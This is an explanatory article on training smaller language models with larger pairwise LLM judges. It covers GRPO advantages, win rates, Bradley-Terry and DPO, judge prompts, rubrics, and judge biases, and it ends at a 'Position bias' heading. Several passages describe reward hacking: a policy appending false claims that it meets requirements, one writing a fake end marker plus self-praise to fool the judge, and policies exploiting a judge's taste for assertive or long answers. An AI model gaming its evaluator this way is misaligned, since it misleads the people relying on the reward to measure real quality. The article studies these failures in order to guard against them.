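# Large language models as pairwise judges for training smaller models

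## How a comparison between two answers becomes a training signal

Pairwise judging is a way to train a language model on tasks that have no checkable answer. A second, usually larger language model reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A training program turns many of these verdicts into numerical rewards and adjusts the first model to write more answers like the winners. Researchers have used the method for tasks such as writing fiction, travel plans and research reports.

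The model in training is the *policy*, and the model that evaluates its answers is the *judge*. A *rollout* is one answer that the policy writes during training. A *group* is the set of rollouts, often eight, that the policy writes for the same request. The policy chooses its words partly at random, so the rollouts in a group differ, and training relies on those differences.

Mathematics and programming tasks don't need a judge of this sort, because a few lines of code can compare a final answer with the known one or run a program against its tests. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a spectrum in *Writing-Zero*, with such tasks at one end, question answering across many subjects in the middle, and creative writing and long conversations at the other end. A short story has no single reference answer. Two excellent stories may have no sentence in common, and readers will disagree about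 which is better.

The usual substitute has been a *scalar reward model*, which learns from human preferences to output one number per answer and no text. Jia and colleagues report a typical failure in creative writing, in which the policy learns to append long explanations of how well its answer meets the user's requirements, even when it does not. This is *reward hacking*, raising the score without improving what the score should measure. Language-model judges are also vulnerable to it.

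### Scoring one answer or comparing two

A *pointwise* judge sees one answer and returns a score or a pass/fail verdict, while a *pairwise* judge sees two answers together and returns a preference or a score for each. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, mostly used pointwise judges that gave whole-number scores from 0 to 9. To get a finer signal, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. For example, if a judge assigns a 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the reward is 7.4.

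Pointwise scores, which a judge gives to one answer at a time, tend to cluster. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a policy's answers grow more alike as the policy improves, until the judge's scores for a whole group fall in a band such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. When the judge scored the same answer repeatedly, its scores varied about as much as the scores of different answers did. The demonstration covers only one example request, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. A comparison needs no fixed scale, because the judge only has to decide which of two answers is better.

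The form of the verdict varies. In *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask the judge for A, B or a tie. Zhang and colleagues have their judge score each answer. They run it twice, with the order swapped, and add up the results to counter *position bias*, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second.

Comparing every pair of answers takes more calls to the judge than scoring each answer separately. Eight rollouts need eight pointwise calls, but they form 28 pairs, and 16 rollouts form 120. *IRPM* (2026) describes comparing the answers to each request as a common way to get rewards from a pairwise judge, and treats this quadratic growth as the main obstacle. Liu and colleagues give the same reason for working mainly with pointwise judges. Tournaments, which a later section covers, reduce the number of comparisons.

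### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score s and makes the chance that A beats B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance and a lead of 2 about 88%. Adding the same amount to every score leaves these chances unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary.

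Researchers mostly use the model to infer scores from verdicts. To train a scalar reward model, they adjust it until its scores make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Each answer gets a single score, so if a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can make all three verdicts more likely than not. Judges do produce such loops. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) handles them by asking the judge about each pair several times and then building a consistent ranking that keeps the best-supported verdicts.

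### One step of GRPO

Most systems in the coming sections train the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt.

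A step starts with a batch of requests. The policy writes a group of G answers to each one, and a reward model or judge supplies a reward r for every answer. The program then works out each answer's *advantage*, meaning how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

A(i) = (r(i) − mean(r)) / std(r)

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in answer i receives the same advantage. The program then changes the policy's weights to make tokens from answers with a positive advantage more likely and tokens from answers with a negative advantage less likely. To keep the change small, the program caps how much the update can gain by moving a token's probability away from its value at the start of the step. It can also penalize the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of itself, but Liu and colleagues left this penalty out by default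 because they saw no benefit from it. The policy then writes answers to the next batch.

Dividing by the standard deviation can turn small score differences into large advantages. Suppose a pointwise judge gives four answers 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86. The standard deviation is about 0.007, so the best answer gets an advantage of 1.41 and the worst −1.41, even though the gap between them may be pure noise. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*, a paper about training an image generator rather than a language model. When they used a pointwise reward, the reward kept rising while the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. To fix this, they replaced the score with a win rate.

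### Four answers and six comparisons

An answer's *win rate* is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If every pair in a group of G rollouts is compared once, that is its number of wins divided by G − 1. For example, a group of four rollouts has six pairs. If A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D, the win rates of A, B, C and D are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

| Rollout | Wins | Win rate | Advantage |
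|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1.34 |
| B | 2 | 2/3 | 0.45 |
| C | 1 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.34 |

The average win rate is 1/2 and the standard deviation is about 0.373, so A's advantage is 0.5 / 0.373, or 1.34. Shen and colleagues compute the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G, which would change the advantages in the table to ±1.16 and ±0.39. In *RRC* the reward is the number of wins times a constant, which cancels in the division, so the advantages are the same as in the table.

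Win rates are more practical here than Bradley-Terry scores. Because A never lost, raising its Bradley-Terry score always improves the fit to the six verdicts, so no finite score is best.

The table doesn't show how much better one answer is than another. A might be a fine essay and the other three barely readable, or all four might be nearly equal in quality. The advantages are the same in both cases, as long as the judge ranks the answers without ties. Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that win counts do reflect how far apart two answers are, because a better answer beats more rivals. Win counts do reflect how far apart two answers are in rank, but two answers of almost equal quality still differ by at least one win.

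Win rates don't remove noise either. A judge that must choose between four equally good answers will still pick winners, and after the division the advantages have the same overall spread as in a group with real differences. Allowing ties helps. Shen and colleagues count a tie as half a win, so if every comparison in a group is a tie, all four answers have a win rate of 1/2 and an advantage of zero, and the policy learns nothing from that request.

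#### Why the reward curve stays flat

The average win rate in the example is 1/2, as it would be for any other set of verdicts. Each comparison adds exactly one win to the group's total, split into two halves in a tie. A group of G rollouts has G(G − 1)/2 pairs and therefore that many wins. Each rollout's win rate is its number of wins divided by G − 1, so the win rates add up to G/2 and their average is 1/2 at every stage of training.

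The training reward therefore cannot show progress, although some rewards of this kind do change slightly during training. The win-rate formula in *ArenaRL* gives neither side credit for a tie, so its average drops as ties become more common. Shen and colleagues add a point for answers in the required format, which can raise the total early on even if the writing has not improved. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the training reward only to check that the reward calculation is working normally, and measure the policy on a separate benchmark.

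Measuring a policy's progress requires comparing its answers with those of a fixed outside model. If the judge prefers the policy's answers on 40% of requests before training and 60% after, the policy has improved, at least according to that judge. Public benchmarks such as Arena-Hard work this way. In Liu and colleagues' creative-writing tests on Arena-Hard, the fixed model was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

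#### Whether counting wins trains a better policy

So far the evidence favours comparison. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a scalar reward model and a text-writing judge from the same 3-billion-parameter model, using the same preference data. The judge was clearly more accurate than the reward model at picking the better of two answers. Most of that advantage disappeared when they trained a policy using the judge's probability of preferring an answer as the reward. With rewards from rankings, the policy's win rate against a fixed opponent on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 35.8% to 41.3%.

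Shen and colleagues tested this more directly by training an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 35-billion-parameter judge, once with pairwise verdicts and once with pointwise scores. The later calculations were the same in both runs. The pairwise version averaged 63.0 over four benchmarks and the pointwise version 57.9. The pairwise version led by 13 points on AlpacaEval 2, about 4 on Arena-Hard, and less than 2 on each of the other two. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard also work by comparing answers, and the judge used in training graded all four benchmarks, so some of the gain may be a better fit to that judge's tendencies.

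### What "fine-grained" can mean

Papers on this subject often promise a "fine-grained" reward, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

A verdict with two possible outcomes carries one bit of information if both were equally likely beforehand, and less otherwise. If answer A had a 90% chance of winning, the verdict carries about 0.47 bits on average. Allowing the judge to declare a tie raises the maximum to about 1.58 bits. Four answers can be ranked in 24 different orders, and identifying one of those orders takes about 4.6 bits, so a single comparison cannot rank the group. Comparing all six pairs can, and it gives four distinct levels of reward.

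In *Writing-Zero*, Jia and colleagues compare each rollout with one reference from the same group and set the advantage directly to +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Zhang and colleagues criticise this as "coarse-grained binary guidance". Their own judge scores both answers in each comparison, but their win-rate formula uses only which score is higher and ignores the size of the difference.

Repeating the same comparison is another way to measure how far apart two answers are. A judge whose verdicts vary from run to run might prefer A to B in 73 runs out of 100, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means A's score is about 1 higher than B's. This method requires many more calls to the judge.

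"Fine-grained" can also mean separate scores for separate criteria. Shen and colleagues give the judge a *rubric*, a written list of three to five criteria for each request, and compute a win rate for every answer on every criterion. This can show, for example, that an answer won all its comparisons on accuracy but lost all of them on clarity, which an overall verdict would hide. Judging each criterion separately took 112 calls per group of eight answers. Judging all the criteria in one call reduced this to 28, and the average score was only 0.8 points lower. GRPO as they use it still needs one reward per answer, so they combine the criteria into a single number before the update.

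The third meaning is credit for parts of an answer. *DeepSeekMath* tried this by giving a reward at the end of each step of a mathematical solution, and a token's advantage was the sum of the normalised rewards from that point on. A win rate scores the answer as a whole, so if A wins because of a strong opening and despite a dull last paragraph, training makes the dull paragraph more likely too. The same can happen with a reward that has many levels and separate criteria.

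### Training on pairs without a reward

Verdicts can also train a policy without a reward number. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, DPO, which trains on requests that each have a preferred and a rejected answer. In the example above, A and D could form such a pair.

The derivation starts from the usual goal of earning a high reward without straying far from a reference model, normally the policy as it was before this training. For any reward function, the best possible policy under that goal has a known form. It takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The constant β sets how strongly the goal punishes straying. Rafailov and colleagues turn this formula around and express the reward through the policy:

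r = β log(policy's probability / reference model's probability) + a term that depends only on the request

The last term is very hard to compute. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers in a pair respond to the same request, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that the program can calculate from the probabilities of the two answers:

loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of preferred answer − log-ratio of rejected answer))

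Here σ is the logistic function, and an answer's log-ratio is the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The two models start out identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Each update gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

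DPO is much simpler to run than GRPO. The judge can make all its comparisons before training starts, the policy writes no new answers during training, and no reward model is needed. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO's training as more stable. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

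The drawback of DPO in its basic form is that the pairs stay fixed. The policy is trained on answers that an earlier model wrote, and these may resemble its own answers less and less as training continues. With GRPO, the judge evaluates new answers from the current policy, including any new faults that appear during training.

### Historical origins

The judges were human at first. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. They asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some of the tasks. A neural network learned a reward from these choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, adjusted to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. Meanwhile, the robot or game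 player trained on that reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human time. Later researchers used the same method to train language models, with people comparing written answers. In 2022, Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI used a language model to make some of the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues describe this line of work as one where humans contribute only a written rubric and a model produces the preferences about qualities such as harmlessness. Liu and colleagues cite the Anthropic paper as the source of RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

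## How the judge is prompted: the MT-Bench template and its successors

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published a prompt for having a language model compare answers in place of people. Judge prompts from 2026 still reuse its sentences. They wrote it to evaluate finished chat assistants, not to train new ones. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, such as writing, roleplay and mathematics. Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

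### The parts of the prompt

The prompt opens with an instruction to "act as an impartial judge" of two AI assistants' answers to a user's question. Without this instruction, a chat model might answer the question itself.

The template then defines the better assistant as the one that "follows the user's instructions and answers the user's question better", and lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider. The list has no weights, so the judge decides how much each factor counts. The same list applies to a travel blog post and an explanation of economic indicators. For mathematics, Zheng and colleagues used a separate prompt that lists only correctness and helpfulness.

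The judge must then compare the answers and give "a short explanation" before its verdict. A language model writes one token at a time, so the explanation can affect the verdict only if it comes first. A later section covers an experiment on this order. Researchers can also check the explanation when a verdict looks wrong.

Three warnings follow, against being swayed by the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The names are only "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", but Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, tended to favour whichever answer was labelled "Assistant A".

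The instructions end with a fixed verdict format. The judge writes A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. The explanation will mention A and B many times, so the brackets let a program find the verdict.

The material to be judged comes last. It includes the user's question because the judge needs it to assess the answers. Each answer sits between lines marking its start and end, so the judge can tell the answers apart even if one contains headings, quotations or text that looks like an instruction. These delimiters matter more in training than in evaluation, because a policy could learn to write a fake end marker followed by praise for itself. A program can guard against this by deleting such lines from the answers before the judge reads them.

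For two-part questions, Zheng and colleagues first tried a separate prompt for each part, but the judge sometimes had trouble finding the assistant's earlier answer. They then put both full conversations into one prompt and asked the judge to focus on the second question.

### How often GPT-4 agreed with people

Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4, which saw every pair in both orders. An answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times, and anything else counted as a tie. These are the rates of agreement on the first part of each question:

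| | Ties included | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Two random judges | 33% | 50% |

The 85% figure became the argument for using language models as judges, but it covers only 859 of 1,343 votes. In the other votes, GPT-4, the person, or both had no clear preference. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with users 87% of the time when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included. When people disagreed with GPT-4 and then read its explanation, they found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

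GPT-4 also agreed with people 85% of the time when it scored each MT-Bench answer separately, again excluding ties. It gave more ties this way, and with ties included, its agreement with people was 60%, compared with 66% for pairwise judging.

Agreement is probably lower in training than these figures suggest. The answers came from six models of very different quality, from GPT-4 itself down to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. Excluding ties, agreement was nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs of models and about 70% for the closest ones. The rollouts in a group all come from the same policy, so they are more like the close pairs.

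### What later prompts changed

Some judges score each answer, as in *ArenaRL*, so that a program can read a margin as well as a winner. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested a related format on five judge models. The judge scored five criteria from 1 to 5 and then gave its verdict in a separate field, so the verdict did not have to match the scores. Agreement with people on 400 MT-Bench comparisons was between 1.0 percentage points lower and 2.2 points higher than with a minimal prompt, depending on the judge, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

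Several prompts from 2026 also forbid ties, which keeps the reward simple but brings back the noise that ties can filter out.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, use a 235-billion-parameter judge to train 8-billion-parameter policies. The judge compares each rollout with a reference answer that GPT-4o wrote in advance, and ties are forbidden. The prompt describes Response A as "a model-generated answer that may need improvement" and Response B as "a high-quality reference answer". These labels could push the judge toward B, so Huang and colleagues add that A may still be better if it follows the user more closely, is safer or fits the requested style.

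The policy's answer always comes first in this prompt, so position bias pushes every rollout in the group the same way. A strong bias could still make all the rollouts win or all lose, and then every advantage is zero. Huang and colleagues also ask the judge for a critique of A that never mentions B, because in their full method the policy uses these critiques to revise failed answers.

They compare three prompts using the same judge and the same 7,500 training requests. The table gives each policy's average over five benchmarks.

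| Reward used in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10 for a single answer | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| Score from 1 to 10 for a single answer, with a rubric | 40.1 | 67.1 |
| Win or loss against the reference answer | 39.9 | 67.0 |

Pairwise judging beat plain pointwise scoring by about four points for both policies, but adding a rubric to pointwise scoring produced the same gain. GPT-4o both wrote the reference answers and graded the benchmarks, which may have helped the pairwise version.

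A reference answer can also help the judge. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders. With the default prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. This fell to 6 when GPT-4 had to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had written without seeing the two answers. *JudgeBench* (2024) describes a similar step in the Arena-Hard prompt, where the judge writes its own answer before analysing the other two. For a short story, a reference is only one of many good answers, and it could make the judge prefer stories that resemble it.

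Other prompts have become shorter. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the opening line of the MT-Bench prompt but drops the list of qualities and all the warnings. The judge writes its critique between one pair of tags and its choice, A or B, between another. Li and colleagues train this judge on 60,000 labelled comparisons. In most of the data, the preferred answer comes first exactly half the time, so favouring one position gives the judge no advantage.

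In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train creative-writing policies with a judge of about the same size as the policy rather than a larger one. A critic model writes five criteria for each request. For a wedding blessing, these included emotional resonance, conciseness and cultural appropriateness. The judge is instructed to compare the answers on each criterion in an "internal thought process" and output only the winner. This leaves it nowhere to write out the comparison, so the instruction can't ensure that the comparison happens.

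*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses, as a baseline, a prompt that has the judge write out its comparison criterion by criterion. The judge first reads only the request and writes four to seven criteria, each as a checkable question. In a second call, it sees both answers. For each criterion, it marks each answer as pass or fail, names the better one and gives a reason. It then names an overall winner. The paper's own method gets its criteria differently.

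### Who writes the criteria

Sun and colleagues tested judges on RubricBench, a set of 1,147 difficult pairs in which superficial features often make the worse answer look better. The judge in the table is gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. Random guessing would get 50% accuracy.

| Source of the criteria | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| No written criteria | 55.2% |
| The judge | 59.0% |
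| A list learned from preference data | 82.8% |
| People | 83.1% |

The same judge did far better with criteria written by people, so its main weakness was in choosing what to check. Sun and colleagues argue that the judge's own criteria describe good answers in general, listing qualities such as clarity and completeness that both answers may have. People more often name the difference between the two, such as a safety warning that one of them lacks.

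Having the judge write its own criteria is the cheapest option, but those criteria may not help. Across five judge models, average accuracy on RubricBench was 57.3% with self-written criteria and 57.4% without any. On three more general benchmarks, self-written criteria lowered gpt-oss-120b's average from 87.0 to 78.5. Self-written criteria also share the judge's blind spots. The judge in *Writing-Zero*, which the section on reference answers covers, also writes its own criteria.

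Rubrics cost the most when people write them, and Huang and colleagues would have needed 7,500 for their training requests. Human criteria can also mislead the judge. In one RubricBench case, a user wanted a polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human criteria rewarded completeness, and the judge picked a long reply that covered topics the user hadn't asked for.

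For their pointwise rubric version, Huang and colleagues had another large model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write five to ten weighted criteria per request. This takes one call per request, and the program can reuse the criteria for every rollout. The policy may learn that model's preferences, including its mistakes.

Sun and colleagues made the learned list in the table by showing a language model pairs of answers with known preferences and asking what set the preferred answer apart. This produced about 1,000 reusable criteria. For each new request, a small network selects six of them, and the program adds up the judge's verdicts using learned weights. Accuracy fell to 64.3% when all six criteria counted equally. The list also has gaps. When a user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction, the learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions over the rewritten text. Sun and colleagues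 did not train a policy with any of these criteria, so their effect on training is unknown.

It also matters when the criteria are written. Sun and colleagues fix them before the judge sees any answer, so the same criteria apply to every rollout. When training their judge, Li and colleagues use a rubric generator that reads both answers first. It can write criteria that capture the real difference between the answers, but it could also pick an answer first and then write criteria that favor it.

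### A worked example

The prompt below is an invented example with three criteria and a per-criterion format like the one Sun and colleagues use.

```
Compare two answers to the same request.

REQUEST
Write a two-sentence note thanking my neighbour for
feeding my cat, Miso, while I was away.

START OF ANSWER A
Thank you so much for feeding Miso while I was away. She was
purring when I got home, so you clearly spoiled her. Dinner
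is on me!
END OF ANSWER A

START OF ANSWER B
Thank you for feeding Miso last week. I enjoyed my trip
because I knew she was in good hands.
END OF ANSWER B

CRITERIA
1. The note has exactly two sentences.
2. The note thanks the neighbour for feeding the cat.
3. The note sounds warm and personal.

For each criterion, give a reason, mark each answer pass or
fail, and name the better answer. Then name the overall
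winner, A or B. Return only JSON.
```

JSON is a text format with named fields that programs can read easily. The judge might return this:

```
{
  "criteria": [
    {"id": 1, "reason": "A has three sentences.",
     "A": "fail", "B": "pass", "better": "B"},
    {"id": 2, "reason": "Both do; A is more emphatic.",
     "A": "pass", "B": "pass", "better": "A"},
    {"id": 3, "reason": "A has a livelier tone.",
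     "A": "pass", "B": "pass", "better": "A"}
  ],
  "winner": "B"
}
```

The program reads the "winner" field and records 1 if answer B won and 0 if answer A won. These numbers go into the win rates. The rest of the output is there to improve the verdict or help people check it.

A program could also ignore the judge's overall winner and calculate one from the criteria. If it counted which answer was better on each criterion, A would win by two to one. Sun and colleagues give an answer 1 point for passing a criterion that the other answer fails, plus 0.25 for being the better answer on it. Without their learned weights, B gets 1.25 points on the first criterion and A gets 0.25 on each of the other two, so B wins by 0.75. The same judge output can therefore reward either answer, depending on the scoring rule.

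The judge's overall verdict can also contradict its own findings on individual criteria. Sun and colleagues describe a case where a judge compared two answers to a programming question using human-written criteria. It found them tied on the first six and A slightly better on the seventh, but still chose B.

### When the program cannot read the verdict

Judges sometimes leave out the verdict, invent a third option or break the format. In a 2023 test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 did this in 2.5% of cases and GPT-4 in none. Even a 2.5% rate would leave about half of all groups of eight rollouts with at least one unreadable verdict among their 28 comparisons, if the errors are independent.

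The training code needs a rule for judge outputs from which it can't extract a verdict. It can ask the judge again, which works best if the judge's output varies from run to run. If that fails, it can drop the comparison and divide each answer's wins by the number of comparisons that remain, or it can record a tie. Choosing A by default would be worse, because it would add a position bias that the judge doesn't have. Counting the failure as a loss for the policy's answer is also risky. A long answer may prompt a long explanation that hits the output limit before the verdict, and the policy would then learn to write shorter answers for reasons unrelated to quality.

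It is better to prevent such errors. Some model providers can force the output into a given JSON structure, and Soumik used this option for Google's Gemini judges. For judges that write free text, Sun and colleagues take the last bracketed letter in the output and ignore any earlier ones. Li and colleagues train the judge to avoid these errors, with a reward of −1 for an unreadable output, 0 for a readable but wrong choice, and at least 1 for a correct choice.

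### Whether warnings against bias work

The MT-Bench prompt included a warning against position bias, yet GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time when the two answers were very similar. Zheng and colleagues did not test the prompt without the warning, so the warning may have helped a little or not at all. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends telling the judge that its evaluation "should not be influenced by the order in which the responses are presented".

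Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested such warnings on three judges, with 500 examples for each type of bias. Their standard prompt contained only a general request to avoid bias. The other prompt named the bias and explained it, for example by saying that a longer answer is not necessarily more correct. The table shows results in percent without and with the specific warning. The order column shows how often the judge gave the same verdict after the two answers were swapped. The other columns show how often it chose the correct answer.

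| Judge | Length | Order | Formatting | False citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0 → 95.2 | 87.4 → 85.6 | 97.6 → 96.8 | 78.8 → 90.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.0 → 94.4 | 80.0 → 83.9 | 95.2 → 94.6 | 71.2 → 82.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.4 → 75.4 | 83.7 → 86.4 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 51.0 → 74.8 |

Warnings about length or formatting had almost no effect. Warnings about order helped two judges and hurt one, but this result is hard to interpret because the added text also told the judge to focus on how closely each answer follows the instruction. Across all seven biases and three judges, 13 results rose, 7 fell and 1 stayed the same, although the abstract reports "consistent improvements" from these warnings.

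The large gain came from warning the judge about invented academic sources. Besides forbidding a preference, the warning states that a citation the judge can't verify is not evidence that a claim is true. This is consistent with the RubricBench result, where the judge improved most when its instructions specified what to check.

The length test used school mathematics problems, with a warning that the judge should look only at the final answer. Essays and advice have no such answer, and extra length may add something useful, so the test is weak evidence of how a length warning would work for them.

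Yin and colleagues found that having each judge check its first verdict for a named bias and then decide again worked better than a warning. Accuracy on the length test rose for all three judges, from 76.4% to 91.6% for Gemma. Consistency when the order of the answers was swapped rose for two judges and fell slightly for gpt-oss-120b. The method takes three calls per comparison, or 84 for a group of eight rollouts. They also tried a separate 8-billion-parameter bias detector from 2025, which helped on the length test but made all three judges less consistent when the order changed.

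Judging each pair in both orders counters position bias without changing the prompt. Soumik did this, recorded a tie when the two verdicts differed, and also asked for scored criteria and step-by-step reasoning. With this combination, Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 63.5% to 71.0%. Swapping alone lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, where every pair has a clear winner and a tie counts as an error. Ties should do less harm in training, because a tie can give each answer half a win.

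Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct for length bias, but the reward can control length directly. *UniCreative* gives 2 points for a win and −2 for a loss, and subtracts up to 5 points when a piece meant to be long is too short or one meant to be short is too long.

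## How reliable pairwise judges are, and what biases them

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to sound better without being better, and counted how often judges changed their verdicts. Pairwise verdicts flipped in about 35% of cases and pointwise verdicts in about 9%. This is a problem when training a policy on pairwise comparisons, because the policy can learn to make the same changes.

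### A test with planted distractions

In one experiment, each judge evaluated pairs of answers from MT-Bench, either by comparing the two or by scoring them separately from 1 to 7. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the judge's lower-ranked answer, with instructions to keep every fact and figure, including the wrong ones. The judge evaluated the pair again, and a flip means that the rewritten answer now ranked higher. The table gives averages over four judges, all Llama or Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

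| Change to the lower-ranked answer | Pairwise flips | Pointwise flips |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| More elaborate | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More ingratiating | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Larger judges were not clearly more consistent. The 70-billion-parameter Llama changed its verdict in 37.8% of its comparisons, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama did so in 32.8%. Position bias probably didn't cause these changes, because the program ran every comparison in both orders and combined the results.

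A flip is not always a mistake, because flips were measured against the judge's own first verdict, and a person might also prefer the politer answer. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which a program could check whether the judges were right. They used 400 requests, each with three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords, and told the judges in the prompt to consider only those rules.

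When both answers followed all three rules and differed only in tone, the correct verdict was a tie. Pointwise judges gave the two answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. Pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt offered that option. The researchers then paired an answer that followed every rule with an assertive one that broke some of them. Pairwise accuracy dropped sharply when the assertive answer broke only one or two rules, while pointwise accuracy hardly changed. Without the assertive tone, both kinds of judge usually identified the better answer.

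### When comparing helps and when it hurts

The usual argument for pairwise comparison is that relative judgments are easier to make and more consistent than absolute scores. Some evidence in earlier sections supports this. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people more often when it compared answers than when it scored them. Shen and colleagues also trained a better policy with pairwise verdicts than with pointwise scores.

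The two sets of results are consistent with each other if comparison magnifies whatever difference is easiest to see. That helps when this difference is also the important one, but hurts when two answers are equally good on the important points and differ mainly in tone, because the judge still tries to pick a winner and has only tone to base the choice on.

Pointwise judges may be more robust partly because they are less sensitive. A judge that gives nearly every answer a 6 is hard to sway with irrelevant features, but it also can't rank a group of rollouts, and the policy learns nothing from a group with equal scores. As a policy improves and its answers become more similar, a pointwise judge therefore tends to provide too little signal, whereas a pairwise judge may strongly reward features unrelated to quality.

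Scoring answers one at a time makes most sense for requirements that a written rule can settle, such as a word limit or a list of facts to include. Comparing them suits qualities without a natural scale, such as how funny a story is, provided the answers really differ. A training program could use both by checking the rules first and comparing only the answers that pass.

The size of the gap may not carry over to current judges, because Tripathi and colleagues used models from 2024 and read the verdict from the probabilities of A, B and "tie". They leave testing judges that write an explanation before the verdict to future work. Testing a rewrite that changes the wording but keeps the tone would also show how many flips come from rewriting alone.

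### Errors that average out and errors that add up

Suppose two judges each score 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 comparisons, and the more assertive answer is better in half of them. The first judge errs at random, so about 100 of its 200 mistakes favour the more assertive answer and about 100 favour the plainer one. The second judge's 200 mistakes all favour the more assertive answer. In training, the first judge's mistakes largely cancel out, while the second judge's mistakes make the policy increasingly assertive.

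Random error still slows training. If a judge is right with probability p, and a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the better answer scores 2p − 1 on average, which is 0.6 for a judge with 80% accuracy and 0.2 for one with 60%. Picking the better answer 95% of the time by majority vote takes 7 independent votes from the first judge and about 65 from the second. Training averages over many requests in a similar way, rather than taking a vote on each pair, so it needs many more requests when the judge is noisy.

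*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) shows how averaging verdicts can give a stable result. Two judges compared the answers of two models ten times at temperature 0, which should make their output repeatable. Individual verdicts still changed between runs, but the same model won overall in all ten. One model was clearly stronger, so the overall result was easier to reproduce than it would be in a close contest.

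A judge's systematic error steers training only if it depends on something the policy can change. If a judge scores every rollout too high by the same amount, the error disappears when the program subtracts the group's average. A preference for long answers is more dangerous, because the policy controls the length of its answers. Leniency does harm when the judge passes everything, which leaves no differences to learn from. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise unsound research proposals, shown one at a time. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B recognised every sound proposal but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A harsher prompt raised that to 55.6% but also made the model reject about a quarter of the sound proposals.

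### Position bias

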